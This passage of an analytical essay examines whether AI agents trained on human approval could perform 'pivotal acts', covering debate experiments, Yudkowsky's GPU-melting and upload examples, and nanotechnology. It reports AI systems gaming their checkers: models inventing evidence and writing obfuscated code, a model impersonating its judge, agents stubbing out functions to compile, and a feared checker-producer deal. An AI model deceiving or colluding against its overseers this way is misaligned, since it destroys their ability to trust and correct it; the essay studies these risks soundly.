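This assumes that the producer is honest, meaning that its bad proposals are bad for reasons unrelated to the check. Suppose instead that training rewards the producer for every proposal that passes. It can get more reward by making better proposals or by making bad ones look better, and since 990 of its 1,000 proposals are bad, it has far more opportunities to learn the second skill. If it learns to get 10% of the bad ones past the checker, she accepts 9 good proposals and 99 bad ones, so only one in twelve is good. Her error rate on bad proposals has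 risen from 1% to 10%, though she is as careful as before, because the proposals have changed.

The producer does not have to intend any of this. Training reinforces whatever passes the check, and a flaw the checker cannot see does not stop work from passing.

Which good proposal she rejects may also matter. If nine of the ten good proposals rest on familiar principles and the tenth rests on a principle that nobody knows, she is most likely to reject the tenth. A checker could approve 90% of good plans and still reject every plan of the kind that Yudkowsky thinks is necessary.

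Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training models on approval made human checkers more likely to accept wrong answers. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human judgement. People then evaluated answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers produced after training, although these were hardly any more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the passage task, and by 18.3 points for programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people usually try.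 The time limits were tight and the models are weak by today's standards, so the figures probably do not carry over to a careful overseer and a modern agent, though better models would presumably also be better at finding what fools people.

### Helping people judge

Christiano's answer is to improve the checker along with the producer. He has proposed using one model both to make plans and to help people evaluate them, so that both jobs draw on the same data and much of the same internal machinery. When a critic doubted that the model's evaluation would keep up with its planning, Christiano asked why a model would learn to plan humanity's overthrow without also learning to recognise such a plan. He acknowledged that the model might plan with knowledge that it does not use when answering people's questions. Yudkowsky expects a different problem, because he thinks sufficiently intelligent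 AI systems could make a deal in which the checker passes a harmful design in return for a share of the gains.

Debate is one way to get such help. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could stop a producer from learning to fool its judge. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the producer's reward rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. When the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected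 the answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic, and stayed close to that peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting the critic to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. They think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters in a similar way.

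For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. In the basic debate experiment, each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The best result, 65.3%, came from combining several people's votes after the debate and giving more weight to the confident ones. Weaker AI models did not benefit as reliably from debate, and some became less accurate.

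*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, found a smaller gain, from 63.2% to 70.1%. In the same experiment, people who began with the right answer and heard only an AI adviser arguing for the wrong one ended up right just 49.3% of the time. This casts doubt on the idea that an agent could win approval for an unfamiliar plan simply by explaining why it would work.

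Debate helped the judges, but an overseer would need to be much more accurate than they were. Guessing would have been right half the time in these experiments. In the earlier example, a checker who was right about 57.6% of good and bad proposals alike would accept about 6 of the 10 good ones and about 420 of the bad ones. At 65.3%, she would accept about 7 good ones and 344 bad ones. This comparison is rather unfair to debate, since the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were non-experts who had read a few hundred words. An overseer deciding on an important plan could be an expert, spend months on it, and demand tests as well as arguments.

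The experiments were easier in another way, because experts already knew the right answers and a debater could state the relevant facts in terms the judge understood. A debater arguing for the air conditioner in the thirteenth century would first have had to teach the judge some physics, perhaps by letting him feel a cylinder grow warm as a piston squeezed the air inside. That might well have worked, but it would have taken more than a few hundred words.

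## Pivotal acts and the tasks that proponents name

How hard a plan is to judge depends partly on its purpose. People who think approval-bounded agents are too weak usually have a pivotal act in mind. Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" in *Pivotal act*, a 2015 entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas from AI alignment.

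The requirement that a pivotal act still matter in a billion years excludes many excellent things. Curing cancer would save millions of lives, but if a misaligned AI killed everyone ten years later, the cure would make no difference to the distant future. Arbital lists curing cancer among the events that do not count as pivotal, along with proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market.

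### What counts as pivotal

"Pivotal" originally covered bad events as well as good ones, so an AI wiping out humanity would have counted as a pivotal event. This made it hard to discuss how difficult pivotal acts are. In a thread titled *launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one participant complained that their answers would be wildly different if they had to include ways of destroying the world. According to Arbital, by late 2021 researchers used the word only for good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". The bad ones are now called existential catastrophes.

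An act can therefore be pivotal without solving the whole problem. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) uses the term more narrowly, to mean an act that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. Some of Arbital's examples would not do that by themselves.

Arbital calls the definition "guarded", meaning that people should take care not to stretch it. Suppose a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for AI safety. A researcher applies to write about self-driving trucks and unemployment, because she knows she can finish that paper. When the funder objects, she argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. All of this may be true, but truckers' jobs are only one of many influences on growth, and growth is only one of many influences on hostility,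 so her paper would hardly change the danger from AI.

A theorem-proving oracle is a less obvious non-example of a pivotal act. People choose a theorem, and a sealed-off AI looks for a proof. A simple program checks the proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. No output would be easier for an overseer to check. The oracle might advance mathematics, and mathematics might help alignment research, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. Arbital says that MIRI would make the oracle a high priority if someone thought of a use that changed this. In the transcript of his 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky says that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else".

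Arbital uses a deck of cards to illustrate how large an effect a pivotal act must have. The aces are superintelligences, with red aces standing for good outcomes and black aces for disasters. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, or makes the dealer 1% slower, is not.

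Arbital still calls the 51% card highly desirable. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The definition sets no exact threshold between a gain of one point, which isn't pivotal, and a gain of eighty, which is, so a card that raised the chance from 50% to 65% would be hard to classify. Whether many small improvements could have the same effect as one large one is a separate dispute.

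People also disagree about whether delaying AGI counts as a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes the use of the term for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a delay can count if someone has a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if the plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives.

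### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run most advanced AI systems. In the 2021 conversation he imagined self-replicating nanomachines that work in the open air, melt every GPU, and do nothing else. In another discussion he added that the machines would have to prevent anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU, or they would cause only a brief and costly delay.

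He was not proposing to do this, and he says it would be needlessly difficult to align because the machines would have to find GPUs all over a complicated world without damaging anything else. In *AGI Ruin*, he calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power that a pivotal act requires. He adds that if it were not an overestimate, burning the GPUs would be the least demanding pivotal act and therefore the right one, and he could not deny advocating it.

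Even as an overestimate, the example shows what kind of ability he thinks is necessary. Bensinger likewise gives building nanotechnology as the rough level of capability for pausing the spread of AGI indefinitely, and says that promising pivotal acts seem to need very new science and engineering. In a later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what thinking it would take to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's answer included finding new ways to represent a problem, working out which questions to ask, and abandoning generalisations that had guided earlier answers. He agreed that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could do only a small part of this, because it cannot invent the necessary concepts. If he is right, the task is limited by insight and not by labour. (Whether such machines are physically possible is a further question.)

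An overseer could easily understand the goal, because a developer without GPUs would clearly struggle to build a dangerous AI. She would have trouble understanding the design of the machines, and even more trouble predicting what they would do outdoors. She could test a few in a sealed room full of old graphics cards, but she would learn little from this about whether they would leave a hospital's scanners alone.

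The plan would also have to deal with people's reactions. Some participants in a discussion of the example pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and that chip designers could study how the nanomachines recognise their targets and then design a chip the nanomachines would miss. Yudkowsky has said that the difficulty of any pivotal act includes whatever people must do afterwards to keep things stable. So the overseer would have to judge how a long contest with clever opponents would go, as well as judging the machine itself.

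### Fifty researchers in a computer

In Arbital's most detailed example, which involves no attack on anyone's property, an AI can build molecular nanotechnology, but its developers do not let it model human minds in much detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, at high speed and with as little error as possible. The AI works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as tests. The developers then copy the minds of about fifty researchers into a computer and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

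In one calendar year, the researchers would do

$$50 \times 10{,}000 = 500{,}000$$

researcher-years of work. That is about 1,370 researcher-years a day, and each of the fifty would live through 27 years between one morning and the next. Even the three months that Yudkowsky gives the first developers of AGI at the low end would last 2,500 years for the uploaded researchers.

Hiring half a million ordinary researchers for a year would provide the same total, but much less progress on work whose steps must happen in order. Suppose that solving alignment takes thirty discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and takes two years. Ordinary researchers would need sixty years, however many there were, while the uploaded researchers would need a little over two days. Arbital stresses this advantage, describing it as decades or centuries of unrushed research, with plenty of time to check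 the work.

The calculation assumes that the researchers can make progress by thinking. If they had to train an AI for a month on ordinary computers to test an idea, they would experience the wait as 833 years. They could pause themselves in the meantime, but the test would still take a calendar month, so a three-month lead would allow only three such tests one after another.

Arbital counts the uploading as pivotal because it would greatly change the researchers' chances of solving alignment, and because there would be no uploaded researchers without it. Arbital does not claim that the uploading would save the world, since the researchers might still fail. An overseer would have to decide whether the copies were faithful. She could slow one down to normal speed, talk to it, and ask the original person's family to talk to it too. These conversations would probably reveal a serious error,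 but not a slight change in values that mattered only after several centuries.

If the copies were faithful, they could become the overseers. Fifty uploaded researchers could actually spend as long considering each action as Christiano's imagined Hugh. An agent trained on their approval might safely carry out plans that no present-day committee could judge. An approval-bounded agent that succeeded at uploading could therefore raise its own limit, but an ordinary overseer would first have to approve its design for the scanner.

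Bensinger has described a similar route. He wrote that the pivotal acts he usually thought about did not involve physically interfering with anyone. An aligned AGI would help people achieve fast whole-brain emulation (running uploaded minds). The emulated people would then build an AI that does what humanity would want if it understood more and had thought for longer. They would have to stop anyone who tried to destroy the world before they finished. Bensinger hoped this would not be necessary if the developers had a large enough lead and the final AI could honestly persuade everyone else to step back. He called that "a big ask", though a smaller one than building the final AI.

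### Smarter people and identical strawberries

Arbital also lists making people more intelligent, which counts as pivotal if the smartest enhanced people are clearly smarter, in kind as well as degree, than the smartest unenhanced people. A gene therapy that raised everyone to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. An expensive treatment that adds five IQ points, and works unreliably on people who are already very smart, does not count. The ability of the best people matters more than the average, presumably because the hope is that a few of them will solve problems that no one else could.

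Enhancement is also easier to approve in stages than nanomachines that spread by themselves. Doctors could treat a few volunteers, watch them for years, and stop if something went wrong. The overseer would not need to understand everything about the treatment, but she would have to wait years for the results.

Yudkowsky's strawberry task is instead a test, and completing it would not save anyone. An AI must place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the level of their cells, though not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Soares has explained that copying a strawberry so exactly requires a very capable AI. The rest of the task tests whether developers can direct such an AI at a goal they chose and keep its effects on everything else small.

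People discussing the task disagreed about what makes the copying hard. One thought that researchers already know roughly how they would do it, by solving a very large number of moderately hard problems and combining the solutions. They expected much of what the researchers learned to apply only to that species, or even to that one strawberry's genome. On this view, the main constraint is labour, and an approval-bounded agent might complete the task in a great many sensible steps. Another participant thought it was wild to suppose that anyone could reduce the task to routine work for graduate students.

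The instruction to do nothing else causes more trouble. One critic pointed out that the AI has to get its atoms from somewhere and may have to invent new technology, so it isn't clear which side effects the instruction forbids. Another thought that even a well-aligned AI might fail, because it would care about the 1.8 people who die every second and would not want to stop once the strawberries were finished. In that case the task could be harder than the alignment problem people need to solve. Although an overseer could check the strawberries under a microscope, she could not search everywhere else for things the AI should not have done.

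During their 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested making progress on alignment faster than people can as another pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would prefer some other pivotal act first.

The table lists these tasks and one more that Arbital mentions only briefly. The last column is inferred from the descriptions, because the people who named the tasks were mostly not discussing approval.

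| Task | Who named it | Capability assumed | What an overseer could not approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melt all GPUs with open-air nanomachines | Yudkowsky, as a stand-in for another act | Designing self-replicating machines that work anywhere on Earth | The design, and what the machines would do outdoors |
| Upload about fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed | Arbital | Nanotechnology, brain scanning and accurate simulation | Whether the copies keep the researchers' judgement and values |
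| Emulate people at high speed, who then build a fully aligned AI | Bensinger | The same, plus emulated people who can solve alignment | The copies, and later an AI that perhaps only they understand |
| Prevent all hostile superintelligences, perhaps temporarily | Arbital | A powerful AI with a limited task | Unclear, because the entry gives no method |
| Greatly enhance human intelligence | Arbital | A much better understanding of the brain | Long-term effects on people's minds, at least until after trials |
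| Do alignment research faster than people can | Ngo | An AI that outdoes human researchers | Whether its solution works on more powerful systems |
| Make two strawberries with identical cells, then stop | Yudkowsky, as a test of alignment | Building living tissue cell by cell | That the AI will do nothing else |

### The act that Yudkowsky does not name

The table leaves out the task that matters most to the argument. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had in mind another act that would be easier to align than melting GPUs, but he did not name it. He explained that every sufficiently powerful act he knew of was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can propose in politics without being dismissed. In *AGI Ruin* he says he expects them to stay there. He uses the GPU example partly because he can assure anyone it offends that he does not plan to do it.

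This makes the claim about approval-bounded agents harder to test. Call the capability needed for the least demanding pivotal act $c_{\min}$, and the most that an approval-bounded agent can do $b$. (Capability is not really a single number, but the simplification does little harm here.) The claim is that $b$ is smaller than $c_{\min}$. If melting the GPUs would work, it takes at least as much capability as the least demanding act, so the claim amounts to

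$$b < c_{\min} \le c_{\text{GPU}}$$

The example supports only the second inequality. Suppose that melting GPUs takes 100 units of capability and an approval-bounded agent has 70. The agent is too weak if Yudkowsky's other act takes 90, but strong enough if it takes 60. Yudkowsky says the overestimate is mild, which suggests a figure near 90, but nobody else can check this without knowing the act.

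Critics therefore gain little by attacking the examples. If someone proved that nanomachines could never survive outdoors, Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he never meant to use them. If someone showed that an overseer could approve every step of the strawberry task, he could fairly reply that completing it would not save the world. But this means the examples also provide little support for the claim, so readers have to rely on his general argument that anything strong enough must be dangerous.

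The unnamed act may also be easier to approve. Yudkowsky rejects the GPU plan because the AI would have to get too many details right. A plan with fewer details would be easier to align, and an overseer would probably have less to check.

Yudkowsky may have good reasons for keeping the plan private, since publishing it could start a political fight that made it impossible to carry out, or give ideas to someone reckless. The claim is still partly testable, because anyone could refute it by describing a powerful enough act that an overseer could approve step by step. In the later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if an AI could invent nanotechnology through trillions of thoughts too shallow for it to notice that humans exist. That result would count heavily against his view of what pivotal acts require.

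Political objections are a separate obstacle from the overseer's difficulty in recognising a good plan. A government official might understand a plan to melt GPUs, believe it would work, and still refuse because it would destroy billions of dollars' worth of other people's property. The same official would also refuse to let an agent trained on outcomes do it, so this obstacle is particular to approval-bounded agents only if the other agent would go ahead without permission.

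### What Yudkowsky and Soares now recommend

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer recommend using AI for a pivotal act. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. They want the world to halt AI research and development, and they want people to become smarter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 report from MIRI, compares several possible futures and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the one where countries build an "off switch" and agree to a halt.

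The book's website explains how the two recommendations fit together. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares firmly answer no. They expect superintelligent AI to outdo even enhanced people, and they call enhancement "no substitute" for a halt. But they think smarter people might find a way out of the situation. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, which invites biotechnology researchers and investors to help, says that alignment is probably solvable in principle, but that today's researchers are far from able to solve it on the first critical try. Enhanced people would start with ordinary human motives, and other people could usually follow their reasoning.

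*Why would making humans smarter help?* gives their reasons for not handing the problem to an AI instead. They say that an AI able to solve it would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people have no way to check whether its proposals are safe or effective. Premise 4 depends on this assumption, which they apply here to alignment research.

Yudkowsky has summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". When someone asked how augmented people would solve alignment, he answered that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped counting on things that sometimes don't work. One critic doubted that people with IQs above 300 and ordinary human drives would be any safer than smart machines. Another participant replied that people already care about each other somewhat, and would probably continue to unless someone radically rearranged their brains. That seems plausible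 for modest changes, but Arbital's standard for a pivotal enhancement requires larger ones.

This recommendation also affects premise 2, because a halt is a plan that people have already devised and any overseer can understand. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he knew of no such plan, but he was thinking of what a few developers could do alone in a few months, whereas a worldwide halt needs governments. *AGI Ruin* says that a halt removes the time limit only if progress in both hardware and software stops completely everywhere. Otherwise it only postpones the danger, though that might give enhanced people time to grow up and start work.

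If a halt lasted for decades, enhancement research might suit an approval-bounded agent. The agent could compare genomes, suggest trials and look for side effects while biologists checked each step. A child born with the first enhancements would still need about twenty years to become a researcher, far longer than Yudkowsky expected anyone to have without a halt.

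## The argument that no safe task is strong enough

Suppose that nobody halts AI development. On Yudkowsky's view, someone then has to make the world safe using whatever AI they can trust, and a tempting idea is to use a passively safe one, meaning a system too weak to do great harm whatever it is aiming at. A pivotal act that such a system could carry out would be a weak pivotal act. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that there are none. He argues for this in points 5, 6, 7 and 11 of his list, and the argument goes roughly as follows (with letters, to keep it apart from the four numbered premises of the wider argument):

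A. A system that is safe because it is weak does not stop the next developer from building a dangerous one.

B. Anything that would stop every other developer is beyond what people can do now.

C. An AI that can do something so far beyond people has to think in ways that make it dangerous.

D. So no weak pivotal act exists.

People often ask Yudkowsky why developers can't use AI only for some harmless job. He usually answers that the job would not stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. He remarks that a sponge is very safe too, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world when it catches up six months later. In other cases, he answers that the job would take an AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

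The conclusion is easier to examine as a claim about a window. Let $c(t)$ be the capability that a task $t$ requires, $h$ the most that people can do without the AI, and $s$ the most that a system can do while remaining passively safe. A weak pivotal act is a task that would end the acute risk period and for which

$$h < c(t) \le s$$

Yudkowsky claims that no such task exists. Other tasks do fall in the window, such as playing Go better than any person, or finding proofs with Arbital's sealed-off oracle. But according to Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma*, any alternative to aligning a powerful AI must be easier or safer, and its success must open a clear path to victory. Playing Go and proving theorems don't meet the second condition.

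*Relevant limited AI*, another Arbital entry, calls it an open problem to describe an AI that passes both. Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in 2022, that nothing of the kind exists and that there is no reason why it should.

Step A is hard to deny, but how much it matters depends on how far safe systems lag behind dangerous ones. A commenter on *Relevant limited AI* argues that a safe AI costing ten times as much as an unsafe one would not solve the problem, because people would deploy the cheaper one unless they were very good at coordinating. The commenter wants safe systems to be nearly as good as unsafe ones at everything, including making things and influencing politics. This standard is demanding but does not require any single decisive act. Someone replying on the same page accepts that the right standard depends on how suddenly AI improves. If progress is slow, a safe system that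 costs 10% more might keep up for years.

### Four ways to be out of reach

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he believes B because people could otherwise do the task now. *AGI Ruin* adds that they can't, because other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who would try to stop them. He concludes that people must turn to a system that can do things "you could not figure out how to do yourself". But people often fail to do things they have figured out how to do.

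Some tasks do need an idea that people don't have. Nobody today knows how to make a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure, so an overseer who saw a recipe for one could hardly tell whether it was any good until someone tried it. If a pivotal act is like this, she may well be unable to approve a plan for it.

People may instead lack labour, as with the parish registers, and then the overseer already understands the plan. Or they may be too slow. Suppose a water main bursts and engineers need a week to work out which of the town's 900 valves to close, but the reservoir will be empty by evening. An overseer who had to approve each move on the day would also be too slow. But the overseer of an approval-bounded agent gives her approval during training. She could spend a week judging the agent's choices in each of a hundred practice bursts, and the trained agent could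 then act in seconds if the real burst was similar enough to the practice ones.

Finally, people may lack political agreement. Any minister can understand a treaty that stops dangerous AI projects, but enough governments also have to sign it. Yudkowsky mocks the idea of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public understanding. He says it would be cool but would not stop anyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that the world might well respond unproductively even if everyone accepted that AI was dangerous. An AI might help by writing honest briefings, which an overseer could read and judge. The overseer would find it much harder to judge an AI that persuaded ministers by exploiting their psychology.

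So only a lack of ideas leads directly to plans that an overseer could not approve. Yudkowsky himself thinks ordinary human science could solve alignment if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries, which means that people could find the ideas, but not in time. A fast enough AI could do the hundred years of thinking, as Arbital's uploaded researchers would, but it could not provide the retries if the first serious failure killed everyone.

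### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes a task that was out of reach because it needed too much labour. Sumner created Bun, a tool programmers use to build, test and run JavaScript code. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and mistakes in handling memory kept causing crashes. The language Rust catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, during which they could not have fixed or added anything else, and he says they would never have done it. Using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he finished the rewrite in 11 days.

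He first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another corrected it. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compilation errors and worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six platforms.

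Sumner could not have read it all. The final change added just over a million lines, or about 64 a minute, day and night, for 11 days. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, compared a lot of the old and new code himself, and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents began replacing troublesome functions with placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

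This is a good example of how much work one person can now supervise when he understands the job, but it is much weaker evidence about approval-bounded agents. Nothing in Sumner's account suggests that Anthropic trained the model only on steps that an overseer approved. The model was also not obviously weak. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that it was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

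The work was also unusually easy to check. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and the test suite made more than a million checks. Gergely lists a very good test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code among the conditions for repeating the feat. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages, but that Rust leaves out of the released version of a program. Sumner's team could fix these faults afterwards, which would not be possible with an irreversible plan.

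The one-year estimate is Sumner's own, and he works for the company that sells the model. Improving Bun also does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The example shows that a task can be beyond people even when they already have every idea it requires, but nobody has shown that any such task would end the acute risk period.

### Whether useful abilities bring dangerous ones

Yudkowsky's case for C is that dangerous abilities come along with useful ones. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without also giving it the ability to drive blue ones, and he expects the same of the skills behind a pivotal act. In point 11, he argues that a narrowly trained system would not be enough. Developers can teach a narrow skill through millions of cheap attempts, but a million failures at building nanotechnology would cost too much, and people would notice long before the thousandth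 failed attempt to burn all the GPUs. The AI would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a job it had never practised, and an AI with such general abilities could also do many things nobody wanted.

This argument is convincing for tasks that nobody can divide into familiar pieces. But each of Bun's files was a fairly ordinary translation job, and only the total amount of work was out of reach. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly argues that developers may need only AI systems they can trust with research projects of about a year. It asks whether a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. One commenter objected that this assumes much of what needs proving, since Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.

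According to the transcript of his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo granted that sufficiently deep problem-solving might lead an AI to try to take over the world, but thought there was probably a lot of room between human intelligence and that level. He pointed out that evolution did very little to make human brains good at science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed. He thought an AGI with the ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

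The two therefore disagree mainly about how wide the gap is. Yudkowsky said that people who do not understand what science and conquest have in common will always overestimate how far they can safely push the science. He also said that he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone, which makes C difficult for others to assess.

### What it means that nobody has named one

Yudkowsky says that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and that nobody has successfully named one. How much this tells us depends on how likely people would be to name one if it existed. Suppose someone begins 30% confident that there is one. If there was a 90% chance that somebody would have found and published it by now, her confidence should fall to

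$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 4\%$$

If the chance was only 20%, her confidence should fall to about 26%.

The lower chance seems more realistic, because people have reasons to keep such ideas private, as Yudkowsky does with the act he has in mind. One person who replied to *AGI Ruin* suspected that some pivotal acts might be much easier than burning all the GPUs, but would not have written about one that seemed likely to work. Another reader, confused that possible acts were discussed so little, suggested a private essay contest with judges who could keep a secret. Fewer people may also be looking for such acts now, because *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* reports that the concept has gone out of fashion.

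Yudkowsky also has an argument that does not depend on the silence. Stopping every other developer takes a lot of power, so he sees no reason to expect that a system too weak to be dangerous could do it. Even some people who dislike his strategy find this persuasive. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* prefers a process shared among many participants to one laboratory acting alone, but quotes this part of the argument and calls it correct. Still, the argument is a reason to expect weak pivotal acts to be rare, whereas Yudkowsky says flatly that there are none. In 2021 he had told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little.

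Someone else defended the claim by arguing that if you can name a weak pivotal act, you do not need an AI to carry it out. This is wrong in general, because Sumner could describe exactly what he wanted done and still needed the AI to do it.

What people "can do now" also changes as their tools improve. One engineer can now finish in days a job that was once impractical for his whole team. If ordinary abilities include what people can do with such tools, $h$ has risen a long way since 2022, and nobody has yet used the tools to end the acute risk period. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though it is unclear whether anyone has seriously tried.

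### A textbook from a box

One reader of *AGI Ruin* proposed a task for the window. Developers would cut a language model off from the outside world and have it write a textbook on AI alignment. The book should be as good as one that ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's ability could write in twenty years, and present-day experts would check it before anyone used it. The reader argued that people evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would surpass them at mathematics long before it surpassed them at lying. The developers could also wipe the AI's memory, have it write several more textbooks, and compare them.

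Critics doubted that an AI would ever be at this stage. One expected that by the time an AI could design nanotechnology, it would be far better than people at hacking and would understand its operators well enough to plan around them. The same critic thought solving alignment is mostly a matter of understanding agents that build and deceive other agents, so a model that understood only mathematics could not write the textbook. Another pointed out that an aligned AI is not much use if someone can hack it, so an AI writing the textbook would need to think like an attacker and might become good at deceiving people as a result. The proposer replied that human security experts can be excellent at their work without being good at manipulation.

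The proposal depends on the AI learning mathematics well before it learns to deceive, and the evidence on this is not encouraging. The small models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained were far from able to solve alignment, but they had already learned to convince people who were short of time that wrong answers were correct.

Even a perfect textbook would not be a pivotal act by itself, since a careless developer could ignore it. Its readers would still have to build a stronger AI and use it to stop everyone else. They would be much better off if the book taught them how to align that AI, but the act that ended the acute risk period would no longer be a weak one.

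### Weakness and approval

Yudkowsky's argument from A to D is about passively safe AI, which is safe because it is too weak to do harm and is therefore not much use for hard tasks. An approval-bounded agent, however, may be very capable, and if it is safe, this is because of what its training rewarded.

He recognises the difference in point 9, where he compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people maintain the features that prevent a meltdown. Training on approved steps might be such a feature. If it is, an approval-bounded agent could carry out a pivotal act even if D is true, because the act would not have to be weak.

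*Relevant limited AI* calls for limiting only some of an agent's abilities, so the system could still be powerful overall. One suggestion is to restrict an AI's options so severely that people can contain it, while leaving it able to find a solution that nobody would have found otherwise. Training on approval also restricts an agent's options, but it discourages those whose merit the overseer cannot see, and the solution could be among them.

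In point 30, Yudkowsky says that people cannot check the plan behind a pivotal act. He calls a plan that people could check "another form of pivotal weak act", so he apparently sees this as the same argument as his claim that no weak pivotal act exists. But it is a separate claim about what overseers can recognise, and he needs it to show that approval-bounded agents are too weak. He also assumes that the AI will use facts that people do not know, which need not be true if the task is held back by a shortage of labour.

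Other parts of the argument apply to approval-bounded agents even without point 30, but they raise different problems. Developers cannot rehearse a real pivotal act, so the agent would have to apply what it learned in safe exercises to a dangerous job, and it might not stay safe when it does. Yudkowsky makes the same point about aligning any powerful AI. Step A applies too, because a developer who skips approval may be faster. An approval-bounded agent that needed three years to make the world safe would be too late if a reckless competitor built something lethal in two.

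## Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build objects by positioning molecules precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such a machine, but Yudkowsky uses the technology as his standard example of what a powerful AI could do. Both melting the GPUs and uploading the fifty researchers depend on it.

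### What Drexler proposed

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they collide in the right way. Drexler wants machines to hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, a process he calls mechanosynthesis. The smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger parts, much as in a car factory. Drexler thinks the common description of this as building "atom by atom" is inaccurate, because the machines would position whole molecules and the atoms would bond in the usual way.

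Drexler calls the complete system a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which tried to develop one, describes its goal in *What is a Nanofactory?* as a system that might fit on a desk. It would take in simple chemicals such as propane and need electricity and cooling.

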